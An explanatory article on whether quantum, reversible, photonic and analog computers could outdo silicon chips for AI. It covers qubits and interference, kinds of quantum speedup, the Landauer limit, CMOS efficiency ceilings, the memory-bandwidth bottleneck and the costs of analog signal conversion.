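# Can quantum computers and other successors to silicon chips be built at practical scale, and would AI run on them?

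## What would make a computer fundamentally more powerful than a silicon chip?

A computer's substrate is the material or device whose changes of state carry out its calculations. For decades, the substrate of nearly every computer has been silicon, patterned with tiny electrical switches called transistors. For most of that time, engineers improved computers by making the transistors smaller. Shrinking them further has become slow and expensive, so researchers and companies are trying other substrates. Optical processors compute with light. Analog processors represent numbers with continuous quantities such as voltages, instead of strings of 0s and 1s. Reversible logic avoids erasing information, because erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat (the Landauer limit). Superconducting logic uses very cold circuits that carry current without resistance. Other groups keep the digital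 design and look for a better transistor. Quantum computers store information in the states of single atoms, ions or small superconducting circuits, and they calculate by rules that silicon chips do not use.

A computer can be more powerful than a silicon chip in two ways. It can perform the same operations with less energy, time or money for each one, or it can solve a problem in far fewer operations. Optical, analog, reversible and superconducting machines and new transistors are all designed to reduce what each operation takes, which helps every program that uses those operations by roughly the same factor, whatever the size of the problem. Quantum computers are designed to use fewer operations, though each one is slower and more expensive than a silicon chip's. This helps only with particular problems, but the advantage grows with the size of the problem.

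### How an AI chip works

A transistor has a control terminal, where one voltage lets current flow through the device and another blocks it. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as one that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and a circuit of many gates can add or multiply two numbers. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in limited precision.

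Today's AI systems are neural networks, and a neural network is mostly large tables of numbers called weights. Running one means multiplying matrices. To get each output number, the chip multiplies each weight in a row by the matching input and adds the products. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions. The million output numbers do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) with thousands of arithmetic units can compute many of them at once.

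The weights must first reach those units, and moving them takes much of the energy. A large model does not fit in the small, fast memory on the processor itself, so chipmakers surround the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of the DRAM found in ordinary computers. Accessing DRAM takes about a hundred times as much energy per byte as accessing memory on the chip, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). It also takes far more energy than arithmetic. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), which compiles other people's measurements, gives 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an operation on 32-bit numbers and 250 to 450 picojoules for an HBM access. A standard 64-bit access fetches two such numbers, so fetching one number takes roughly 95 to 170 times as much energy as one operation. A chip can reuse a number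 many times once it has fetched it, which spreads that energy over many operations. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly finds that memory traffic dominates a GPU's energy use mainly when the program does little arithmetic per byte.

Generating text is that kind of program. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a language model can process a whole prompt in parallel, but it then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the weights. Nvidia's Rubin chip has eight HBM stacks that each deliver about 2 terabytes a second. Reading 70 billion one-byte weights from all eight takes a little over 4 milliseconds. Multiplying and adding them takes 140 billion FLOPs, which a chip capable of a thousand trillion FLOPs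 a second finishes in about 0.14 milliseconds. The arithmetic units spend the rest of the time waiting for data. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users with each pass through the weights.

Memory bandwidth has fallen further behind arithmetic speed. Between 2012 and 2022, by Ma and Patterson's count, the rate at which Nvidia's GPUs perform 64-bit operations rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Two companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid this bottleneck by filling very large chips with fast on-chip memory, but language models outgrew that memory and both companies had to add external DRAM. So even if a new substrate did arithmetic with no time or energy, an AI company would still need both to move the weights.

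### Qubits, gates and measurement

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1, and a number called an amplitude for each. Amplitudes are complex numbers and can be negative. When both are nonzero, the qubit is in superposition. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude, so the two squared sizes add up to 1. Measurement also destroys the original amplitudes, so a qubit that has just given 0 is now in state 0.

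A quantum program is a sequence of gates, each of which changes the amplitudes of one, two or three qubits by a fixed rule. Two gates are enough to show what is new. The Hadamard gate turns a qubit's amplitudes (a, b) into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The controlled-NOT gate flips a second qubit if the first is 1 and otherwise does nothing. Two qubits have four possible results, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and therefore four amplitudes:

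| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hadamard on the first qubit | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Controlled-NOT | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Hadamard on the first qubit again | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

After the controlled-NOT, measuring both qubits gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time, never 01 or 10. The qubits are now entangled, so the pair cannot be fully described one qubit at a time.

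If the two Hadamards are applied one after the other without the controlled-NOT, the amplitude for 10 becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the amplitude for 00 becomes 1, so the first qubit gives 0 every time. The two contributions to 10 have opposite signs and cancel, which physicists call interference. A coin flipped twice, by contrast, is still random. As the table's last row shows, the cancellation fails once the second qubit carries a copy of the first one's value, and all four results become equally likely. Stray atoms and fields can have the same effect as that second qubit, so engineers need error correction.

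Interference can also save work. To check whether two hidden bits are equal, a classical program has to look up both. A quantum program puts one qubit in an equal superposition of the two positions, then makes a single lookup that uses a helper qubit to reverse the sign of a position's amplitude if the bit there is 1. A final Hadamard gate gives the result 0 an amplitude of half the sum of the two signs, and the result 1 an amplitude of half their difference. The result is therefore always 0 if the bits are equal and always 1 if they differ. This takes one lookup instead of two, but it doesn't reveal the value of either bit.

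David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa extended the trick to a list of N bits that are either all the same or exactly half 0s and half 1s. To tell which, according to Ronald de Wolf's lecture notes, *Quantum Computing* (2019), a quantum program needs one lookup, while a classical program that must never be wrong needs N/2 + 1. But if occasional errors are allowed, a classical program can check 21 random positions and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, however long the list is. The quantum program's large advantage then disappears.

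### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer at once

It takes four amplitudes to describe two qubits, eight to describe three, and 2ⁿ to describe n. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and 300 qubits have more amplitudes than the visible universe has atoms. It is also easy to put n qubits into a superposition of all 2ⁿ possible inputs and run a function on all of them with one pass of the circuit. This is the source of the popular claim that a quantum computer tries all the answers in parallel.

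Measuring n qubits yields only n bits, and Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no method of measurement can extract more. If the qubits are in an equal superposition of every input paired with its answer, measuring them returns one of those pairs at random. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* that anyone who wanted a random answer could have picked one without a quantum computer.

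De Wolf notes that an ordinary probability distribution over n coins takes 2ⁿ numbers to write down, just as a state of n qubits does, so the size of the description doesn't by itself make a quantum computer more powerful. Unlike probabilities, which only add, amplitudes can cancel. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange the gates so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and those to the right answer reinforce each other, without knowing in advance which answer is right.

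The 2ⁿ amplitudes can still reduce how much has to be sent between two people, depending on what the receiver wants to know. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which one person sends another a long list of numbers encoded in the amplitudes of a few qubits. If the receiver only wants to know how much the list overlaps with another one, the encoding has no advantage over ordinary bits. But to let the receiver tell which of two families of lists it belongs to (technically, a subspace or its orthogonal complement), a classical sender would need exponentially many bits.

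### Kinds of speedup

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with n, the number of bits in the input. Growth like n² or n³ is polynomial and growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. A quantum algorithm has a polynomial speedup when the classical method needs at most some fixed power of the quantum number of steps. The speedup is quadratic when that power is two, so that the quantum machine needs about the square root of the classical steps. It is exponential when the classical count grows exponentially and the quantum count only polynomially. For a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps classically:

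| n | Classical steps | With a quadratic speedup | With an exponential speedup to n³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 64,000 |
| 80 | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 512,000 |

The standard example of a quadratic speedup is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, which finds one marked item among N in about √N lookups, while a classical search needs a number proportional to N. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on this √N scaling, as *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009) recounts.

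A quadratic speedup helps only when a problem is large enough to make up for the quantum computer's slower steps. Suppose, with invented speeds, that a classical chip checks a billion items a second and a quantum computer takes a thousand steps a second. Both need about 17 minutes to search a trillion items, which takes the quantum computer about a million steps. This break-even point is called the crossover. With a million classical chips, the crossover moves to 10²⁴ items and a running time of about 32 years. Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, expects it to be a very long time, if ever, before a quadratic speedup gives a practical advantage, because error correction adds so much overhead to each quantum step.

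*The Structure of Promises in Quantum Speedups* (2014) gives about n³ steps for factoring a number of length n with the quantum algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The work of the best known classical method grows faster than any fixed power of n, though a little slower than a true exponential. Shor's speedup is, strictly speaking, superpolynomial, but people in the field often call it exponential.

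Shor's algorithm works because factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern that interference can pick out. Most problems have no such pattern, and theorists have long conjectured that large speedups are impossible without one. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest support. It proves that a classical algorithm can imitate, on most inputs and with only polynomially more lookups of the input, any quantum algorithm that makes its lookups in a fixed number of parallel rounds. The conjecture is still open for algorithms with many successive rounds. A 2022 result by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry fits the conjecture less easily. They found an exponential speedup for a search problem built around a completely random function, though the solutions also have to fit an error-correcting code, which supplies a pattern of its own.

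In the panel discussion *Future of Quantum Computing* (2025), Aaronson said he expects quantum computers to give big speedups on fairly generic problems that are themselves quantum, such as predicting how the electrons in a molecule behave, because these problems already have the structure of quantum mechanics. He has also called simulating physics and chemistry probably the best shot at an economically useful application.

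### What stays out of reach

Given enough time and memory, a classical computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, so the two differ only in the number of steps they need. A classical program can simulate a quantum computer by storing the list of amplitudes and applying the gates to it one by one. A quantum computer can also run any classical circuit, because the circuit can be rebuilt from one type of quantum gate, the Toffoli gate.

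Computer scientists expect even quantum computers to have firm limits. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a classical computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, in that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One example is deciding whether a delivery route can visit every town within a given distance. Factoring is in NP, but experts strongly believe that it is not NP-complete. Few expect a fast quantum algorithm for the NP-complete problems, though nobody has ruled one out. Nobody has proved that quantum computers have a large advantage in general either, as Lanes, Beji and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A framework for quantum advantage*. A fast classical way to factor might exist, although almost no one thinks so.

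### The test of practical scale

A machine has reached practical scale when it is large, reliable and cheap enough to beat the best silicon machine on a task that someone needs done. Google's 2019 experiment shows why the choice of task matters. Its 53-qubit chip drew samples from the output of a random sequence of gates, which Google said would take a supercomputer far longer, but de Wolf calls the task "rather useless". The result was also so noisy that, by Aaronson's account, the chip scored about 1.002 on a scale where guessing scores 1 and a perfect machine scores 2. Lanes and colleagues argue that claims like Google's remain unsubstantiated until someone can verify the samples. They work for IBM and Pasqal, which build quantum computers, so they have an interest in how such claims are judged, but their demand for a checkable answer is reasonable.

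DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, applies a similar standard. *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) describes a programme to find out whether any quantum computer design can reach "utility-scale" operation by 2033, meaning that its computations are worth more than they cost. Beating silicon is a stricter standard in one respect, because silicon computers keep improving in both hardware and software. In 2018, for example, Ewin Tang found a classical recommendation algorithm fast enough to eliminate the exponential speedup of a well-known quantum one.

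The same test applies to machines designed to make each operation more efficient, but the hard part is accounting for the whole system. An optical chip that multiplies matrices with a tenth of the energy must still be more efficient than a silicon chip after including memory, the conversion of signals into light and back, and any loss of accuracy.

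## How much better than today's chips do the laws of physics allow?

The best-known physical limit on the energy of computing applies to erasing information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

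### Where the Landauer limit comes from

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was. Before the erasure, the device that stores the bit may be in either of two states, and afterwards it can only be in one. Entropy measures this uncertainty. A device with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so erasure lowers the device's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the device and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so erasing the bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

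For example, a box with a wall down the middle and a single gas molecule inside can store one bit. The molecule stands for 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. To erase the bit, an experimenter removes the wall and pushes in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half, whichever side it started on. Squeezing a one-molecule gas to half its volume at a constant temperature takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which leaves the box as heat.

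In a laboratory experiment recounted in *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025), Bérut and colleagues used a tiny bead in a laser trap as a bit and erased it while releasing close to the minimum heat. That minimum applies only to infinitely slow erasure, and faster erasures release more heat. In *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, a single-author preprint, Potapov (2026) objects that people still judge real hardware by the infinitely slow case.

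Cooling a chip lowers the limit for the chip itself but not for the whole system, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat out into the warm room. At 4 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit releases as little as 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules, a seventy-fifth of the room-temperature figure. But the second law of thermodynamics requires at least (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules of work to move one joule from 4 kelvin to 300 kelvin. The room therefore receives at least 75 times the heat that the chip released, so the total is no lower than the limit at 300 kelvin. Real refrigerators need more work than this minimum, which is a problem for superconducting logic because it works only when very cold.

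### How many bits does a FLOP erase?

To convert this limit into a maximum number of FLOPs per joule, we also need to know how many bits each FLOP erases. A widely used estimate comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. It uses a FLOP on 8-bit numbers. Two numbers go in and one comes out, so the operation erases 8 bits. The note adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10 erasures. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per joule. By the note's estimate, today's chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 factors of ten.

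The figure for today's chips is slightly generous. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists Nvidia's B100 chip at 10 trillion FLOPs per joule with 4-bit numbers, but 5 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers on both sides of the comparison widens the gap to 6.8 factors of ten.

The number of erasures matters much more. An ordinary digital multiplier works roughly as people do on paper, forming every one-digit product and then adding them up. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (circuits that add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). The same layout for 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. These gates and adders output 176 bits in total, and the circuit overwrites nearly all of them when the next pair of numbers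 arrives. The chip also has to add the product to a running total and control the whole process. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit FLOP.

| Bits erased per FLOP | Ceiling, FLOPs per joule | Room above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 factors of ten |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 factors of ten |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 factors of ten |

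At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the gap is still 30,000-fold. Cutting the erasures to 10 per FLOP would require a multiplier that clears its intermediate results without erasing them, and such a circuit already uses reversible logic. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to what non-reversible machines could reach than the limit of 6.5 factors of ten that Forethought gives for them.

The gap can also be enormous if fewer erasures are counted. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) counts only the 12 or so bits that identify a language model's next token, and finds that today's hardware uses about 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion FLOPs per token. At 10 erasures each, that is 1.4 trillion erasures, about a hundred billion times as many as 12. The smaller count is correct only for a computer that erases nothing but its final answer. *Thermodynamic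 Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits of this sort "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", which seems right.

### The room left in conventional silicon

Nearly all of today's chips use CMOS, which builds digital circuits from complementary pairs of transistors. Ho and colleagues at MIT and the research group Epoch AI estimated how efficient CMOS could become if engineers kept the basic design and optimised everything else.

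A CMOS circuit stores a bit as electric charge behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes carries charge across it. The chance of this on any one attempt is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. A barrier of only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, fails half the time. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so there are up to 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances for an error every second. With a barrier of 60 kT, this simple formula gives about one error every nine days. That barrier is 87 times the Landauer limit, and a conventional chip turns the stored energy into heat each time a bit switches. If a FLOP takes 1,000 switches, a joule is enough for only about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

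Wires use energy as well, because each switching transistor has to charge the wire to the next one. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage, so lowering the supply from about 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut it by a factor of 12. Below about 0.2 volts, though, circuits become so slow and leaky that the energy per operation can rise again.

Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range, drew random values from the ranges and computed the efficiency each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOPs per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about five in either direction. To compare this with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOPs per joule, they assumed that a 16-bit FLOP takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number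 of bits. On that assumption, the ceiling is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, and they estimated a 50% chance that progress stops by the time chips reach that level.

Chips have improved since the original estimate. At 16 bits, the B100 performs 2.5 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule, so the ceiling is about 120 times higher. Going from 16 to 4 bits raises the ceiling 16-fold but the B100's efficiency only fourfold, so at 4 bits the ceiling is 470 times higher. Both gaps are consistent with the original estimate, given its fivefold uncertainty.

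However, the estimate assumes wires of the length found inside the arithmetic unit and ignores the energy used to fetch numbers from memory outside the chip. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching takes about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 picojoules for a 4-bit weight. That is as much energy as a B100 uses for 200 operations, and a chip at the CMOS ceiling would use the same amount for about 94,000. Unless memory improves too, most programs would therefore get only a small part of the 200-fold gain. The estimate also excludes analog and optical machines, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic.

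### Are AI chips near their useful end?

People have long predicted that chips will stop improving. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors available for a given price doubles about every two years, has already stalled by some measures and is close to physical limits by others, according to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made a stronger claim about AI chips in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He wrote that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and have since gained only from one-time additions, including 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (units built for multiplying matrices), high-bandwidth memory, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements in how GPUs work together in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

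Dettmers reasons that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data, because a larger memory lies farther from the arithmetic units. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. He argues that a manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOPs a second), but the memory could not deliver data fast enough to use that capacity.

His claim about number formats is well supported. In remarks published by the US National Academies, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, also credited the past decade's efficiency gains more to shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4, than to smaller transistors. This source of gains is running out, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more. Nvidia's own figures, in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, show that the latest step, from 8 bits to 4, made training 1.9 times as fast and inference (running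 a finished model) 3 times as fast. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less on most of the reported tests.

But published figures contradict Dettmers's claim that GPUs no longer improve. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* gives 0.78 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per joule for Nvidia's A100 of 2020, 1.43 trillion for the H100 and 2.5 trillion for the B100, more than a threefold gain with no change in number format. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the energy for a trillion 16-bit FLOPs fell by about 31% a year and that the price of computing speed fell at a comparable rate, which also contradicts Dettmers on performance per cost.

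The same study's figures do show progress slowing. A trillion 16-bit FLOPs took 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. Energy use fell 11-fold in the first four years and 2.9-fold in the next four. These figures come from the chips' rated power and peak speed, so they are a poor guide to performance on programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory, the programs that concern Dettmers.

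Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that large training runs, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3, often use only about 20% of the FLOPs their chips could perform, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He argues that better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the rest. He adds that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they show little of what the newest chips can do. The two men debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

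The headroom Fu describes is real but limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a factor of five, and 4-bit training, by Nvidia's figure, would bring the total to about ten. Dettmers could also cite the low inference figures in support of his case. In the previous section's Rubin example, a model that serves one user at a time keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy only about 3% of the time, because they are waiting for weights. Software can raise that percentage, but it can't make the memory itself faster. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the waste comes from poor software and how much from data movement.

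Chips are still becoming more efficient, but total energy use is rising faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, with data up to September 2026, still gives about 40% a year. The same page reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months. New chips are also faster partly because they draw more power. The newest accelerators draw 1,000 to 1,200 watts, compared with 300 watts for earlier data-centre GPUs, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). If efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, the 120-fold improvement remaining under the CMOS estimate would be reached in about 14 years.

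### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer does not have to erase any. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out the input from the output. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so you can't tell from a 0 which of the three it was. A reversible version, such as the Toffoli gate, keeps the inputs. It takes three bits, a, b and c, leaves a and b alone, and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b, and applying the gate again sets it back to 0.

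The leftover inputs and intermediate results would soon fill the memory, so the machine also has to clear them without erasing them. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed how in 1973. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer into empty memory, then runs the program backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value. This roughly doubles the number of steps and temporarily needs extra memory, but only the answer ever has to be erased.

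Reversible logic saves no energy, however, if the circuit still discharges its wires abruptly at every switch. An ordinary circuit charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V by connecting it to a fixed-voltage supply, which delivers CV² of energy. Half of that energy becomes heat in the circuit's resistance R, however small R is, and the other half becomes heat when the wire discharges. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually over a time t. The current is then CV/t, so the heat, which is the current squared times R times t, equals CV² × RC/t. Lowering the voltage just as slowly returns most of the stored energy to the supply. A full cycle wastes 10% of CV² if each ramp lasts 20 times RC, and 1% if each lasts 200 times RC.

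So a tenfold saving in energy per operation means circuits that run about ten times slower, and a company needs about ten times as many of them to do the same work. Total power still falls tenfold, but the company has to buy the extra chips. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Running ten slow chips at the same price instead would save about $2,700 of electricity and add $270,000 in hardware costs. Nvidia's margins explain much of that price, but even at $3,000 a chip the extra hardware would cost $27,000, ten times the saving. The trade looks better where the power supply is the bottleneck, or if the lower heat lets manufacturers stack many layers of cheap circuits.

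Transistors also leak a little current all the time, so longer operations lose more energy to leakage. Beyond some point, slowing down further wastes more energy than it saves. The power supply, too, must be very efficient, because it has to deliver a rising and falling voltage and recover the energy on every cycle.

Vaire Computing, a London start-up, has built a chip called Ice River to test such a supply. Its resonator passes energy back and forth with the logic. The chip is made with an older 22-nanometre process. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives it an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, where any factor above 1 is a net saving. The adder figure agrees with Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, which reports that the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip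 on the same computation. Ice River handled data at 500 megahertz, a little over a quarter of the H100's clock rate.

A saving of 30% is modest compared with what the theory permits, and an adder is a small part of an AI chip. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had focused on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised. She said its second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. When Vaire first claimed in May 2025 that it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified the result.

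Students at MIT, including Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, built small reversible processors in the 1990s. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States have simulated a simple fully adiabatic circuit. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* explains that they are doing this work because ordinary efficiency gains will slow once engineers have used up the easy ones. No reversible chip has yet run an AI model using less energy than a GPU, and Vaire's published measurements are too small in scale to show whether one could.

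### Limits on speed

Reversible logic has no known minimum energy per operation, but physics also limits how fast any machine can compute. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that quantum mechanics caps the rate at which matter can process information. Seth Lloyd's later version of this limit allows at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where E is the system's total energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For one kilogram of matter, that is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also uses a limit proportional to total energy.

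Lloyd's bound on the speed of a one-kilogram computer counts all the energy in its mass, E = mc², as available for computing, but in an ordinary chip almost all of that energy is in atomic nuclei and does no computing. An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, using 1,000 switches for each, is still more than 10³⁰ times below the bound. Heat, wires and memory would stop engineers long before they got near it.

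## Can light, analog circuits or thermal noise do AI's arithmetic more cheaply?

Some physical systems can multiply numbers and add up the products without logic gates. When light passes through tinted glass, the brightness on the far side is the original brightness times the fraction the glass lets through. Engineers have built analog processors around this effect and around a similar one in electrical circuits. Some companies use the electrical noise in transistors, which ordinary chips spend energy to suppress, to generate the random samples that certain AI models need.

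### Multiplying with light

A photonic processor starts and ends with digital numbers. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* describes a chip that reads the input numbers from its memory and uses a digital-to-analog converter to turn each one into a voltage. The voltage sets what fraction of a light beam a modulator lets through. The beam then crosses a second modulator, whose setting represents the weight.

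Suppose the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5 and their weights are 0.5 and 0.2. The first beam leaves with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of its original brightness and the second with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Both beams land on the same photodetector, which produces a current proportional to the total light it receives. The current therefore represents 0.5, the sum of the two products, and an analog-to-digital converter turns it back into bits. Brightness can't be negative, so one common solution is to use separate paths for positive and negative weights and subtract one current from the other.

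A 64 × 64 array copies each of its 64 inputs 64 times and does all 4,096 multiplications at once. Lightelligence reports a delay of 150 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for the optical step. Photonic quantum computers, which store qubits in single photons, are a different kind of machine.

### Multiplying inside the memory

An analog memory array is a grid of wires with a resistor at every crossing. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage across it times its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. The conductance stores the weight and the voltage on the row represents the input. If one row applies 0.1 volts to a conductance of 20 microsiemens and the next applies 0.2 volts to 30 microsiemens, the currents are 2 and 6 microamps. Both flow into the same column wire, and a converter reads their sum, 8 microamps.

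In an in-memory chip, each memory cell also does the multiplication, which saves the large amount of energy needed to fetch weights from outside memory. IBM has built one with 64 cores that can run deep networks, according to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. But every weight needs its own cell, so a model with 70 billion weights would fill about 4.3 million arrays of 128 × 128 cells.

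The chip also stores conductances with slight errors, which stay the same on every use. *ASSERT* (2026) studies how this affects diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. The persistent errors can push every step the same way, whereas errors that changed randomly between steps would partly cancel. The paper's method compensates by adjusting how much fresh randomness the model adds at each step.

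The reported gains for in-memory computing are large, but the comparisons are weak. *ASSERT* cites an earlier in-memory system with more than 100 times the speed and energy efficiency of Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card released in 2020. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) reports a speed more than 1,000 times that of data-centre chips, but the result is for a software simulation of the analog processor running a kind of AI model that suits it.

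### The cost of conversion

An N × N array does N² multiplications for each set of N inputs. It needs N conversions to turn the inputs into voltages and N more to read the outputs, or 2/N conversions per multiplication, so larger arrays need fewer conversions for each multiplication. If each conversion takes 1 picojoule, an illustrative figure, a 128 × 128 array uses 256 picojoules on conversion to do 16,384 multiplications, or about 16 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per multiplication.

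| Array size | Conversion energy per multiplication |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 500 femtojoules |
| 16 × 16 | 125 femtojoules |
| 64 × 64 | 31 femtojoules |
| 128 × 128 | 16 femtojoules |
| 512 × 512 | 4 femtojoules |

Nvidia's B100 performs 5 trillion 8-bit FLOPs per joule, so one multiplication and the addition that follows it take about 400 femtojoules. A 4 × 4 array would therefore use more energy per multiply-and-add than the B100 on conversions alone, while a 128 × 128 array would use one twenty-fifth as much as the B100, not counting the laser, the control circuits and the memory. *LightIN* describes a small photonic chip from 2026 that multiplies matrices of up to 4 × 4 at a precision of about 6 bits. It uses 1,875 femtojoules per multiply-and-add, more than four times the B100's figure.

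The 2/N rule also assumes that the weights stay fixed. A photonic processor too small to hold the whole model has to keep loading new weights, and each one needs a conversion. If the weights change after every set of inputs, the 128 × 128 array performs 16,384 extra conversions, and the energy used rises from 16 femtojoules to more than 1,000. Reusing each set of weights for 64 sets of inputs lowers it to about 31 femtojoules. Language models allow such reuse on long prompts, or when one chip serves many users at once.

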